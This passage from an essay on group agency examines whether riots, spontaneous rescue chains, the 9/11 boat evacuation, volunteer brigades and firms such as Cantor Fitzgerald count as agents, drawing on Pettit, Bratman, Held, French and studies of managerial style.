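Rioters interviewed afterwards have an obvious reason to make their actions sound principled. The physical damage is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what anyone says later. But it doesn't show why people chose the bank, and opportunity may have played a part. St Pauls was also only one riot. Still, an account that leaves no room for limits on what crowds do can't explain it.

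### Does the pattern belong to the crowd?

The pattern to test is roughly that the crowd drives the police out of St Pauls and spares its residents. This pattern doesn't depend on particular people, since participants could come and go during the evening, and other residents who felt the same way would have acted much as they did. But if visiting football supporters had taken their places, the limits on what the crowd attacked would probably have disappeared, because the visitors wouldn't have known or cared which shops were local. A company can train new employees who have never heard of its aims, whereas newcomers to a crowd can copy what they see, but nobody has the job of teaching them.

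The pattern also persists when people's private aims differ somewhat. Some people in the crowd may have wanted revenge on the police and others excitement, yet they mostly kept to the same targets. A resident who wanted to rob the corner shop could expect her neighbours to object. But if most residents had stopped resenting the police, no rule or office would have kept the attack going.

Circumstances changed during the evening, and the results were more impressive than in Pamplona. The chase ended once the police had left, as we would expect if people were chasing them to make them leave. It is harder to tell what the crowd would have done if officers had come back by another road or offered to talk. Individuals would have had ideas, but the crowd had no procedure for choosing between them.

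It is less clear whether members' group-independent attitudes already explain the pattern. A resident's belief that "we don't harm our own" isn't strictly group-independent, because she wouldn't hold it if she didn't see herself as part of St Pauls. But unlike the sailing club's secretary, who carries out a decision she opposed, each person in the crowd acts on a norm that she accepts and expects her neighbours to accept. We can explain what they attacked and what they spared by attributing only this norm and these expectations to the individuals. Allport was therefore right that the crowd has no mind beyond those of its members, but wrong to think that being in a crowd only intensifies what people would do alone.

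### Could a mob still be an agent?

Baker and Ebling are more willing to call a crowd an agent. Their paper *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* lists educational bureaucracies, large non-profit organisations and nation states as central examples of group agents, and adds "perhaps even some mobs, crowds, and riots". They don't argue for the addition, and their own account makes it difficult to defend. They write that people take part in a joint action because they have attitudes with similar content, whereas a group agent's attitudes may differ entirely from those of its members. By that standard, the people of St Pauls performed a joint action.

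Baker and Ebling also think that members of a large group agent often feel that what they do isn't their own, as when an official signs a policy she would never have chosen. People carried along by a mob may say something similar, which could be why mobs seem to belong on the list. But this feeling is weak evidence that a mob is an agent, because someone caught in the circling crowd at Pamplona also loses control of where she goes, even though no group has decided it for her.

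The philosopher Raimo Tuomela's account supports a better argument for counting crowds as agents. *Group Actors* (Gehring and Marx, 2023) explains that Tuomela held that even an unorganised group can act as an agent if its members reason in the "we-mode", committing themselves collectively to a goal and acting for the group's sake. This resembles Reicher's description of St Pauls, so a defender of Tuomela could say that the crowd had its own goal for one evening. But even during that evening, nothing in the crowd determined how it would respond if its goal became impossible or its members disagreed.

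Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, argues that the people in a crowd don't need a shared intention to act together. He imagines a ballet company of narcissists who would each happily perform alone. They follow their parts because a domineering choreographer has assigned them. None of them intends a joint performance, yet they are dancing together. In his view, people act together if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps to explain why they all conform to it. In another of his examples, footprint-shaped stickers in a subway station keep passengers from colliding. Passengers who step on the stickers carry out the plan without needing to know that it exists.

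The second condition excludes coincidences. If two strangers pick up plastic bottles on the same beach on the same day, they have the same end but aren't acting together. Salomone-Sehr also says that people can share a plan nobody designed, when some patterns of activity survive and others die out, roughly as in natural selection. The handkerchiefs at Pamplona seem to fit his account, because a custom guides what people do and explains why they all do it at once. The circling doesn't, since it follows no plan. The riot is a harder case. "Get the police out" is a very incomplete plan, but Salomone-Sehr allows plans to be incomplete, and some targets caught on while others didn't, which is at least similar to selection.

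His account makes it easier to say that a crowd acts together, but it doesn't make the crowd a group agent. In the ballet, the choreographer has the plan, and the dancers as a company have no view about it.

### How a crowd could take up a new aim

A crowd's targets can change without any decision. *The evolving normative dimensions of "riot"* describes how a riot widened as people saw that the police couldn't respond. Their success made them feel more powerful, so they turned to older grievances and desires. Each new success encouraged the next, and the crowd never weighed one aim against another.

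Suppose someone had proposed, once the police had left St Pauls, to stop the attacks and demand an official inquiry. The economist Michael Bacharach's theory of team reasoning suggests how people might respond without a leader. Gehring and Marx describe it as changing the question from "what is best for me?" to "what is best for us, and what is my part in it?" Each person imagines a coordinator who picks the best outcome for the group and hands out tasks. This can work when one answer is obvious to everybody. If some people think an inquiry is best for St Pauls and others think it is best to keep fighting, they will imagine different instructions, and the crowd will split.

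They would need a way of making decisions that also bind those who disagree before they could adopt the new aim as a group. Suppose 300 residents meet in a church hall the next morning. They agree to decide by majority vote, pay into a common fund, and elect three delegates to speak for them. If 160 vote for an inquiry and 140 for more fighting, the meeting has an aim that nearly half of its members reject. Like the sailing club's secretary, a treasurer who voted to fight may still pay for leaflets that call for an inquiry. The delegates would still know what to ask for if a hundred people went home and others took their seats.

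The common fund matters as well as the vote. In the sociologist James Coleman's theory, which Gehring and Marx use, people create a corporate actor when they pool resources and adopt rules for using them. Each member then loses the right to use her contribution as she likes. If the meeting required unanimity, the 140 could protect their money, but the fund might sit unspent. If a majority or the delegates could spend it, some members' money would go to things they opposed. The people in the previous night's crowd didn't have to make this choice because they hadn't pooled any resources.

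## Spontaneous rescue groups

Bathers who link arms to reach a drowning child are better organised than the crowd in St Pauls. Each person knows what the chain is for and what she has to do, and depends on the people beside her. Yet they have no officers, no rules and no history, and they will probably never meet again. Pettit uses them as his main example of people who act together without forming an agent.

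### Intending something together

What the bathers have is a joint intention. Pettit and the philosopher David Schweikard set out conditions for joint intention and joint action in 2006, and List and Pettit restated them in their 2011 book. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, gives the later version, on which people jointly intend to pursue a purpose when:

1. each of them intends that they together promote the purpose;
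2. each intends to play her part;
3. each forms these intentions because she believes that the others have formed similar ones;
4. all of this is a matter of common awareness, so that everyone knows it and knows that the others do.

A bather can intend *to* hold out her hand, but not *to* form a chain, because a chain takes other people. She can still intend *that* they form one, which is why the first condition uses the word "that". Pettit and Schweikard say this requires her to want it to happen and to be able to do something about it. Someone at the water's edge can do something about it, unlike someone watching from a passing aeroplane.

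The third condition excludes two swimmers who each set out for the child without noticing the other. The condition also matters because the rescue is dangerous, and a bather who doubts that anyone will follow her has good reason to stay out of the water.

These conditions draw heavily on Bratman, who also requires that people's plans mesh. If one bather starts a chain from the pier and another from a sandbar, both want a chain, but they still have to settle where it will begin. Their motives can differ, with one caring about the child and another wanting to impress a friend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, Bratman treats a shared intention as a feature of a group of individuals. Pettit's four conditions likewise mention only what individuals intend and believe.

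The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a rival view, in which people who act together always form a group that literally intends something. When two people caught in the rain say "we are running to the shelter", the intention belongs to whatever "we" refers to. John Searle rejected this view, and even Gilbert, who speaks of plural subjects, denies that there is an extra entity above the individuals. The view would also make group agency too easy to achieve, because two strangers who lift a pram up some steps would count as an agent while they were lifting it.

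### The raft and the cliff

In Pettit's beach example, the circumstances make joint action almost inevitable. Everyone can see that a child is in danger and that the others want to save the child. Nobody can or will attempt the rescue alone. Forming a chain is the obvious plan, and anyone who starts one can expect enough others to join.

Pettit then varies the scene and asks how the same people would have responded as a group. In one variation they have a life raft within reach, and in another they are out hiking and see the child on a crumbling cliff edge. He says that nothing about how the group is organised settles these questions, or even gives us reason to think they have answers.

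The bathers have a plan for this rescue, but they lack what Pettit calls "a plan for making plans". Suppose the beach had a volunteer lifeguard club whose members have agreed to follow the captain on duty. If a child is stuck on a cliff, the captain can decide whether to send for ropes, and the others will fetch them, even if they have never discussed cliff rescues. The club has a way to turn its general purpose into a particular plan when something happens that no member foresaw.

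This higher-level plan gives a group what Pettit calls purposive flexibility, the ability to adjust that the kitchen robot shows with its bottles. The club has an answer to the cliff question, though it may be imprecise because captains differ.

### Panama City Beach, 2017

A rescue much like Pettit's example took place at Panama City Beach, Florida, on 8 July 2017. A rip current, a strong flow of water away from the shore, had trapped two boys, and seven people who went in after them soon needed rescuing too. No lifeguard was on duty, and the police had decided to wait for a boat, according to The Independent.

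In USA Today Network's *Panama City Beach Rescue*, Shaun Jernigan reportedly gathered the first few people in the human chain, and Derek Simmons shouted at onlookers to join. About 80 people did. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *A riptide swept away a Florida family* (2017), the chain stretched more than 100 yards towards the swimmers, with people who couldn't swim in the shallows and others up to their necks. It stopped a few feet short. Simmons's wife Jessica, a strong swimmer, had paddled out on a boogie board she had found while picking up litter. She, her husband and a few others towed the swimmers to the end of the chain, children first, and the people in it pulled them to shore.

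It isn't clear how many people the chain saved. The popular figure is nine. The Red Deer Advocate's *Beachgoers form human chain to rescue family in water* cites Larry Couch, the city's deputy fire rescue chief, who said that two people were already back on the beach when his crew arrived and the chain was helping six others. Firefighters later brought in two of those six. By his account, the chain would have saved four people, and it may also have helped the two on the beach.

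The people at Panama City Beach faced something close to Pettit's raft question, because they had boogie boards and surfboards. A safety expert told Inverse that throwing swimmers anything that floats, even a cooler, is better than forming a chain. Jessica Simmons took out a board while others built the chain, and it helped close the last gap, but nobody had assigned her to do this. She and her husband were there only because of a last-minute decision to eat dinner by the beach. We can only guess whether someone else would have thought of using a board if they had eaten elsewhere.

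### A difference of kind or of degree?

A critic may object that a human chain is more robust than Pettit suggests. When someone tires, her neighbours can close the gap or a person from the beach can take her place. When the current carries the child sideways, the chain can swing round to follow. The Florida chain probably had people to spare. Its 80 people spanned 100 yards, which is less than 4 feet each. An adult with arms outstretched covers at least 5 feet, so 60 people could have spanned the same distance.

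Pettit counts the kitchen robot as an agent, which strengthens the objection. The robot copes with different bottles on a table, and the chain copes with different waves and tired arms, but neither could adjust to a cliff. If a narrow range of adjustments is enough for the robot to be an agent, the raft and cliff cases can't by themselves show that the chain is not one.

A better reason is that the bathers' own wishes explain the adjustments. A man closes a gap because he wants the child to live and can see that the chain is about to break. He needs no instruction from the group, and he would have swum out alone if he had thought it would work. The robot's wheels and gripper have no wishes, so we can explain their movements only by a goal of the whole robot. In this respect the chain differs in kind from both the robot and the sailing club, whose secretary sold a boat she wanted to keep.

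The bathers' wishes also determine whether a chain forms at all, and replacing one person can change the outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a simple model of collective behaviour. Suppose 80 people are on a beach. One will go in first, another will join once one person is in the water, another once two are in, and so on up to someone who waits for 79. Each new link brings in the next person, and all 80 end up in the chain. If the person who waits for one is replaced by someone who waits for two, nobody is willing to go in second. The first volunteer stands in the water alone and no chain forms, even though the other 79 people are the same as before.

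The psychologist Tyler Towne gave USA Today Network a similar explanation of the Florida rescue. He said others become much more likely to join in once a behaviour reaches a critical point, provided there is a clear plan that seems likely to work. Jernigan's first links and Simmons's shouting may have supplied the early joiners that the model requires. That would make the two men important to the rescue, but it doesn't show how many others would have stepped forward in their place.

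The bathers could easily have had a plan for making plans. If all 80 had been willing to follow Derek Simmons's instructions even when they thought he was wrong, he could have decided for the group that afternoon what to do with a raft, a rope or a second group of swimmers. But people seem to have joined because the chain made sense to them, not because they had put him in charge. To find out, an observer would have had to see whether they obeyed when he called everybody back to the beach while half of them still wanted to go on.

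So people who follow a plan because each of them likes it differ in kind from people who have accepted a way of deciding that also binds those who disagree. Groups that have accepted such a way of deciding also differ in how much it covers. The bathers might have obeyed Simmons about where to stand but not about whether to risk their lives, while a lifeguard club's members may have accepted its captain's authority over both.

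### Half a million people by boat

The boat evacuation of Manhattan on 11 September 2001 is a harder case, because it lasted much longer and the task changed during the day. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, people who ran south were trapped at the water. Hundreds of boat operators and their crews then took half a million people off the island within nine hours, according to the University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk*. AmNY's *Armada of Heroes* gives half a million as an upper estimate and says the boats included commuter ferries, tugboats, party boats and historic sailing ships.

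If the figure is right, the boats moved about 930 people a minute on average. With 100 people on each boat, moving everyone would have taken 5,000 crossings, or more than nine departures a minute. It is hard to imagine one person planning every crossing.

James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf of the university's Disaster Research Center reached New York two days after the attacks and stayed for two months. They recall in Power & Motoryacht that they later interviewed captains, crews, waterfront workers, harbour pilots and Coast Guard officials, many of whom traced their routes on harbour charts. Kendra told Delaware Public Media (2016) that people broke the disaster into "bite-size chunks". A captain needed to know where people were waiting and where she could land them, but she didn't have to understand the attacks or count everyone who was stranded.

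The boats had some direction. The Coast Guard broadcast a call for all available boats, and harbour pilots helped to direct traffic off the southern tip of the island. But according to the University of Delaware's account, Kendra found that what leadership there was consisted of communicating, coordinating and "letting things happen when they worked". It helped that many of the mariners already knew one another and the harbour. This makes them less like Pettit's strangers on the beach, and makes it harder to say how well a fleet of newcomers would have done.

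The evacuation easily passes two of the robustness tests. If one boat left to refuel, another could pick up the people waiting. Boats that had carried people out of Manhattan also began to bring in rescue workers and supplies, which is a bigger adjustment than moving a human chain to follow a swimmer. But to decide whether the flotilla was an agent, we need to know who made these adjustments.

The Disaster Research Center's typology classifies groups by whether they are doing their usual tasks and whether they are using a structure that existed before the disaster. The sociologists Russell Dynes and Enrico Quarantelli, two of the center's founders, developed the typology in the 1960s from fieldwork on disasters.

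| Type of group | Tasks | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Usual | Existing | Police officers direct traffic around a damaged street |
| Expanding | Usual | New | A Red Cross branch takes on hundreds of volunteers to run its shelters |
| Extending | Unusual | Existing | A tugboat company carries passengers |
| Emergent | Unusual | New | Strangers on a beach form a human chain |

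The Manhattan flotilla fits more than one row. A ferry company that carried passengers across the river was doing its usual work with its usual crews. A tugboat company counts as extending because it kept its managers and captains but gave them a new task. The coordination between the companies emerged that day, as captains, pilots and people on the piers worked out who would land where.

This suggests that much of the flotilla's flexibility came from group agents within it. A tugboat company may have had no plan for carrying office workers, but its manager could send a boat to do so and its crew would go. The company had a plan for making plans, which the flotilla as a whole doesn't seem to have had. If half the captains had wanted to keep evacuating people while the others wanted to switch to carrying supplies, each captain or company could have decided separately. The Coast Guard could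 have ordered boats out of the harbour, but a public authority's power to give orders doesn't make the boats one agent, any more than a speed limit makes drivers one agent.

The typology doesn't quite match Pettit's distinction, because it classifies groups by whether their structures are old or new, not by what the groups can decide. An emergent group could elect a coordinator within an hour and agree to obey her. It would still count as emergent, but it would have moved from joint action to something like agency.

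### The moles of Tlatelolco

Some emergent groups outlast the emergency. On 19 September 1985 an earthquake killed thousands of people in Mexico City. Volunteers crawled into collapsed buildings, including a large apartment block in the Tlatelolco housing complex, to look for survivors. They became known as *los topos*, the moles. Some of them later formed a standing rescue brigade, the Topos de Tlatelolco, and registered it as a civil association. Its members have since travelled to disasters abroad, such as the 2010 earthquake in Haiti.

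Registration alone did not make the volunteers an agent, since a group could register and never meet again. Repeated rescues wouldn't have been enough either. If the diggers of 1985 had kept one another's telephone numbers and turned up separately at the next earthquake, they would have performed a second joint action without becoming an agent.

The important step was to accept a procedure for making decisions between emergencies, such as whether to travel, whom to send and whom to train. Under Mexican law, a civil association has a general assembly, which decides by majority vote, and directors, who carry out its decisions. If the assembly votes 20 to 15 to send a team abroad, a member who voted against may still help pack the helmets, so the members' separate wishes no longer explain everything the group does.

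The same step allows the group to survive turnover. An earthquake struck Mexico City on 19 September 2017, exactly 32 years after the 1985 earthquake. Someone who had crawled through the rubble at 25 was now 57, so a brigade that relied only on its founders would have struggled. A brigade that can recruit and train people can take on newcomers who lack the founders' experience or would not have gone into the ruins unasked.

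Several separate brigades now use the name Topos, so an observer has to specify which one she is testing. The same is true of the "Cajun Navy", a name for the private boat owners who rescued people in Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Several organisations later adopted the name. A statement that the Cajun Navy decided something may be true of one of these organisations, but boat owners don't make a joint decision just by using the name.

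### Who sets up the group?

If the volunteers became an agent by adopting a procedure, it seems that something must have adopted it. The brigade couldn't have, because it didn't yet exist as an agent. Townsend calls this a bootstrapping puzzle. If the people are still just a collection of individuals, they can't take a step that requires unity, and if they are already an agent, they don't need to take it.

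Pettit and Schweikard's solution is that joint action comes before group agency. The members jointly set goals and a procedure for adding more, settle on judgments to guide them and a way of developing those judgments, and determine who will act for the group on each occasion. A joint intention requires only individual intentions and beliefs, so no group agent has to exist beforehand.

Townsend accepts part of this. He asks when people have any reason to care about being consistent as a group, and imagines a television station that asks three viewers about replacing one of two programmes with Olympic diving. Two of the viewers want the diving, but each would drop a different programme, and the third wants no change. So a majority wants the diving, but a majority also opposes dropping each programme. The viewers have only disagreed with each other, but the station can't satisfy every majority.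 If the viewers bought the station, they would have to solve this problem themselves, because they would have a schedule to fill. A shared purpose can therefore give people a reason to organise before they are an agent.

Townsend doubts, however, that people can jointly intend to turn themselves into one rational agent. To intend an outcome, a person has to see herself as actively bringing it about. His example is someone who hopes to discover, completely by accident, that a partner is having an affair. She can wish for this but can't intend it, because a discovery she helped bring about wouldn't be an accident. Likewise, he argues, people who reason on behalf of a group no longer act as autonomous agents but as parts of the group's machinery, and they can't intend beforehand to perform that role.

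The comparison with planning an accident doesn't seem to work, because people can plan to follow a majority vote and still follow it, whereas a planned event is not an accident. The member who packs helmets for a mission she opposed is also acting intentionally and for her own reasons, as Pettit's account of acquiescence requires. She may be part of the mechanism through which the group acts, but she can still decide to stop packing and resign.

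Townsend mentions a related worry, which he credits to O'Madagain, about procedures that settle issues in a fixed order or give some members' views extra weight. The group has to choose the order or the experts, and that choice seems to require a procedure already. If every procedure required an earlier one, no group could begin, but the first procedure needs only each person's consent. Suppose 12 volunteers arrive at a ruined building and one proposes voting on where to dig. If all 12 agree, they have a rule without having voted on it. When they later vote seven to five to start at the north end, the five have a reason to dig there too. If the five dig at the south end instead, the rule never really governed what the group did.

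Townsend tentatively suggests that recognition by outsiders helps make a group an agent. Some theorists think people can become trustworthy because others trust them, and something similar could happen with groups. A foreign government that wants help after an earthquake needs to know whom to call and who will answer for the team, which gives volunteers a reason to appoint someone.

Recognition can't do this alone, as the aftermath at Panama City Beach illustrates. Within a day the story of the human chain had reached Europe and South America, and reporters pursued the few rescuers they could find. But most of the 80 had left the beach, and nobody had taken down their names, USA Today Network reports. The case suggests that outsiders' attitudes have little effect unless somebody is there to answer for the group. It doesn't refute Townsend, because praise is a weaker kind of recognition than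 holding a group to its promises.

### Blame for failing to organise

People who never organise may also deserve criticism. The philosopher Virginia Held argued this in her 1970 article *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* By a random collection, she means people who happen to be in the same place and have no method of making group decisions. In one of her examples, strangers in an underground carriage watch one passenger kill another, although together they could have stopped him without much risk. Held thinks the collection can be morally responsible for failing to act when any reasonable person could see what to do and that it would very probably turn out well.

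Held also considers a case in which the right action isn't obvious. Passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They could free him in more than one way, but they can't agree on which, and he dies. She argues that they may be responsible for failing to form a group that could have chosen a method, though she doesn't blame them for failing to choose a particular one.

This appears to conflict with Pettit's view, since it's odd to blame something that isn't an agent. The blame is also hard to transfer to individuals. If a chain needs 60 people, anyone who stayed on the beach can truthfully say that going in alone would have achieved nothing.

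But each person could have taken a smaller step, such as suggesting a plan, promising to join if enough others did, or agreeing to follow whoever seemed to know most about rescue. If the passers-by neglected these steps, we can blame each of them without supposing that the collection was an agent. If they all made sincere offers that street noise drowned out, they still failed to save the man, but it is hard to see what anyone did wrong. The individual version therefore seems to keep what is convincing in Held's argument but gives up her claim that the collection itself is responsible.

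Her condition that the action will very probably turn out well also limits the blame. In the popular account of Panama City Beach, seven of the nine people needed rescuing because they had gone in to rescue someone else. The expert Inverse interviewed advises people who can't swim to stay out of the water even as part of a chain, because they are on their own if it breaks. Onlookers would have had a reasonable excuse for refusing to link arms, but less of one for not collecting the boards and coolers on the beach and having the strongest throwers throw them to the swimmers.

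## Firms

A firm has had a way of making decisions since its founders set it up, unlike the passers-by in Held's example, who let a trapped man die because they had no way of choosing between rescue plans. A firm usually also has people whose job is to tell outsiders what it has decided. Pettit therefore treats firms as standard examples of group agents. Many economists disagree, and some think a firm behaves much like a market.

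### How a company gives its word

Suppose a ferry company promises an island school that a boat will leave for the mainland at eight every weekday morning. The manager who signs the letter won't steer the boat, and the captain may never see the letter. The school can rely on the promise only if several people will act to keep it.

In Pettit's account, they do this by acquiescing in their roles. Shareholders, directors, managers and crews each do what their position requires and accept that the others may do what theirs require. A mechanic can complain about starting at six, but she doesn't insist on approving the timetable before she checks the engine.

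Members also need something definite to acquiesce in. Pettit takes the simplest arrangement from Thomas Hobbes, who thought a company of merchants could let one person speak for all of them. This spokesperson states the company's aims and beliefs, updates them and gives members their tasks. He may decide everything, or leave most things to routine and step in when there is trouble. Few companies work like this. Most make these decisions through votes, committees and delegated powers, with some check on the inconsistencies that majority voting can produce.

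When someone with this authority announces that the company will run the boat, her announcement gives the company that plan, because the crew and the office are ready to act on it. A journalist who said the same thing might only be describing a plan the company already had. This difference affects which excuses the company can make if the boat doesn't sail.

People sometimes merely report their attitudes. Townsend, in *Groups with minds of their own making*, gives the example of someone in therapy who finds that she has an unwelcome desire. If she never acts on it, she can explain that she misread herself or that the desire has gone. Asserting something is riskier because it leaves her fewer excuses. A woman who says that the ice will hold avows a belief. If she then refuses to step on it, she can say that she heard a crack and changed her mind, but not that she was mistaken about what she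 believed. If she has promised to cross, she can't use a change of mind as an excuse either.

| How the speaker expresses the attitude | "I was wrong about my own mind" | "I have changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Available | Available |
| Avowal | Ruled out | Available |
| Promise, or pledge | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Pettit argues that a company's authorised statements are always at least avowals. The spokesperson didn't work out the company's attitude from evidence, so she can't blame misleading evidence if she gets it wrong. In its letter to the school, the company goes further and pledges an intention. If no boat comes, the company can point to a storm or another good excuse. Otherwise it has to apologise, and perhaps pay for another boat.

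A speaker who gives up excuses has more to lose if she doesn't live up to her words, so she is easier to believe. The school might sell its own boat because of a promise from the company, but not because of a rumour about the company's plans. A company can't pledge to go on believing that a boat is seaworthy, because that belief has to depend on what inspections find. But it makes some commitments without saying anything. Everyone expects firms to respect property, so a firm that has never disclaimed this expectation can't keep a customer's luggage and say that it changed its mind.

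This is conversability in practice, and it bears directly on internal robustness. If the manager who signed the letter leaves in August, her successor still owes the school a boat in September, even if he thinks the deal was bad. By contrast, nobody on the beach in Florida could have committed the next day's bathers to anything.

But what a company's spokesperson says doesn't seem to settle what the company thinks. Suppose the ferry company announces that safety comes first, yet pays its captains a bonus only for arriving on time. Captains who sail in thick fog are then doing what the company rewards. Pettit can answer that the words create an attitude only if members acquiesce in them, and here they haven't. In that case an observer has to study rosters and bonuses to find out what the company wants, and its spokesperson may have been sincerely mistaken about it.

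Townsend objects instead to Pettit's model of a person, not to the claim that groups can fit it. Pettit thinks people make up their minds by supervising their own attitudes, for instance by checking whether their beliefs are consistent. Townsend thinks this misdescribes how people relate to their beliefs from the first-person point of view.

### Rules for recognising a decision

Lawyers treated groups as single parties long before philosophers asked whether they were agents. In the early third century, the Roman jurist Ulpian held that debts owed to a corporate body are not owed to its members, and that the members do not owe the body's debts. He added that it makes no difference to a town council whether all, some or none of its members remain the same. In the 1240s Pope Innocent IV, who opposed excommunicating whole corporate bodies, described them as persons by fiction. Pettit notes that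 medieval lawyers were mainly interested in what a guild, a monastic order or a parish could do in law, such as own property and go to court.

Legal status alone doesn't make a company an agent, just as registering as an association didn't make the rescue volunteers in Mexico City one. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French looked instead at how companies make decisions. He argued that each has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is a chart of positions, which sets out who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of rules, usually part of the company's established policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's.

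French discusses a vote by Gulf Oil executives to join a uranium cartel. One executive might have voted yes to please his superior and another because he was tired of the meeting. Their votes still count as Gulf Oil's decision if the people authorized to make it followed the company's procedures and the decision carries out corporate policy. Gulf Oil's reason for joining is then the one found in its policy, which may not be any executive's own reason. If the same executives had agreed over dinner to buy a racehorse with company money, the purchase would not count as the corporation's act under French's rules.

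French's proposal explains how private motives can differ while the company's decision stays the same. But it could also let a firm whose written policy forbids bribes disown every bribe its managers pay. To prevent this, French would need to count the policy people actually follow, as with the bonuses for punctual captains.

Other philosophers think all this can be true without the corporation being an agent. In *Institutions, Roles, and Agency*, Gab quotes Manuel Velasquez's view that calling an organisation morally responsible is an "elliptical (and somewhat dangerous)" way of blaming certain people in it. Gab favours theories in which an institution's actions consist of what its members do in their roles. He thinks these theories have neglected how a person relates to her role, which matters because most roles leave her some discretion. Such a theory can accept that roles outlast the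 people in them, so its predictions about turnover needn't differ from those of a theory that treats the firm as an agent. Both sides should therefore care about what happens when a firm suddenly loses the people who filled its roles.

### Cantor Fitzgerald

Cantor Fitzgerald, a brokerage that dealt mainly in US government bonds, had its headquarters on floors 101 to 105 of the World Trade Center's north tower. The attack on 11 September 2001 killed everyone in the office at the time, including 658 of the firm's employees. Cantor lost roughly 69 per cent of its 960 New York staff (Fox News, *Cantor Fitzgerald*) and 29 per cent of its about 2,300 employees worldwide (The Washington Times, 2002). FIA's *Remembering September 11* describes the 658 as about two-thirds of the total workforce, but that fraction fits only the New York staff.

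Cantor was ready to trade when the US Treasury market reopened on 13 September. Its electronic trading subsidiary, eSpeed, had recovered in 47 hours, according to Institutional Investor's *Joseph Noviello of eSpeed*, although 180 of eSpeed's employees had died. Finextra's *Lutnick vows eSpeed will become a "business miracle"* reported that eSpeed had lost a third of its employees and half of its senior leadership. *Attacks emphasise need for continuity planning* notes that Cantor and eSpeed had kept operating in European and Asian markets since the attack.

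Much of the recovery depended on systems Cantor had put in place before the attack. In February 2001 eSpeed had opened a data centre in Rochelle Park, New Jersey, in addition to those in London and the north tower. The new centre was already running some of the main products when the attack happened. eSpeed also had developers and operations staff in the United States and Britain. eWeek's *eSpeed Lifts Cantor Fitzgerald* reports that the attack destroyed about 250 servers and an estimated 1,000 workstations, but the source code and data survived.

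Two people who knew how to use what was left also survived, both by chance. Joseph Noviello, the chief technology officer who had built and maintained the trading systems, was due to go on a fishing trip. Howard Lutnick, who ran both Cantor and eSpeed, was taking his son to his first day of kindergarten, according to Haverford College. If both had been at their desks, the code would still have been in New Jersey, but it's hard to say how quickly anyone could have used it. Noviello told Institutional Investor that the company had "lost a lot of intellectual knowledge, inspiration and passion".

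Cantor's voice brokerage, the part of the business that depended most on particular people, did much worse. Its brokers arranged trades by telephone and had once handled about a quarter of the Treasury bond trades made outside exchanges. FIA writes that Cantor closed most of this operation and put its resources into eSpeed. A broker's knowledge of his clients presumably died with him, whereas eSpeed's software was already linked to 650 financial institutions. The same loss of staff therefore had opposite results in two parts of the firm, which a single assessment of Cantor's internal robustness would not show.

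Closing the voice desks was also an adjustment to changed circumstances. Cantor kept matching buyers and sellers of Treasury bonds by the means it still had. A traffic jam on a ring road can't change its methods like this. eSpeed made its first quarterly profit, $7.8 million, in the last three months of 2001, but WatersTechnology's *eSpeed's Next Move* reports that it later lost market share and struggled to find new revenue.

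Fox News describes the survivors as determined to keep the company alive and to honour the people they had lost. A sceptic could compare Cantor's recovery with the human chain in Florida, since perhaps the survivors kept the company going because each of them wanted to. Their motives surely explain some of the hours they worked, but explain less about later employees. By May 2002, according to The Washington Times, Cantor had replaced about 425 of those who died, and many of the newcomers can't have known the dead.

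The firm's treatment of the families is a better test of whether it could commit itself. Lutnick stopped paying the missing employees four days after the attack. On 19 September, according to the *Cantor Fitzgerald* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the firm pledged to give the families 25 per cent of the profits that would otherwise have gone to its partners for five years, and to pay for ten years of health care. It had completed the profit-sharing by 2006. TheBlaze's *Cantor Fitzgerald* (2011) puts the total at $180 million.

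This was a pledge in Pettit's sense, since "we've changed our minds" wouldn't have been an acceptable excuse in 2004. It committed people who joined later and partners who gave up a quarter of their profits. But Lutnick, who had lost his brother in the attack, ran the firm for all five years, so the case doesn't show that a successor without his reasons would have kept the promise.

The firm had changed leaders once before, in 1996, when Lutnick took control from its dying founder, Bernie Cantor. But Cantor Fitzgerald is only one firm, and it is famous because it survived, so we need larger samples to find out what usually happens to firms that lose their staff.

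### When the chief executive changes

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed slightly more than 500 senior managers who each worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999, and for at least three years at each. The sample covered about 600 companies. If a company borrows more after a certain manager arrives, and the next company to hire her does too, the borrowing may be her style. Bertrand and Schoar estimated the equation

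yᵢₜ = αₜ + γᵢ + βXᵢₜ + λCEO + λCFO + λOthers + εᵢₜ,

where yᵢₜ is a policy of company i in year t, such as its level of debt. αₜ captures what was special about the year, γᵢ what was lasting about the company, and Xᵢₜ its changing circumstances, such as its size. The λ terms are the effects of individual managers, with separate groups for chief executives, chief financial officers and others. εᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained.

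They then compared how well the equation fitted with and without the manager terms. They measured fit by adjusted R², the share of variation the equation accounts for, with a deduction for the number of terms it uses.

| Policy | Without manager terms | With all manager terms |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 91% | Over 96% |
| Cash holdings | 77% | 80% |
| Debt relative to company size | 39% | 41% |
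| Earnings relative to interest payments | 31% | 41% |

The improvement was about 11 percentage points for the number of acquisitions and more than 5 for the return on assets. Some managers had large effects. Companies in the sample averaged about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile of the distribution of effects lowered that number by 0.49, and one at the 75th percentile raised it by 0.44.

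The equation's company terms include the effect of anything that stayed constant, such as the influence of a founder who never left, so the 2 to 11 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of what a firm does is determined by its managers. Bertrand and Schoar also say that they aren't estimating what managers cause, because companies don't hire at random. To check the timing, they pretended that each manager had joined her second company three years early, and the link between her two companies' policies almost vanished. So the changes weren't already under way before she came, but the board may still have hired her to make them.

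Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found that firms' policies didn't change unusually much after a chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the firm's plans, such as sudden death. After other departures, they did find unusually large changes, especially where the firm probably had a wide choice of successors. They also found no sign that managers carry a style from one employer to the next, and concluded that the standard statistical test for style is unsuitable. An earlier version of the paper, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007.

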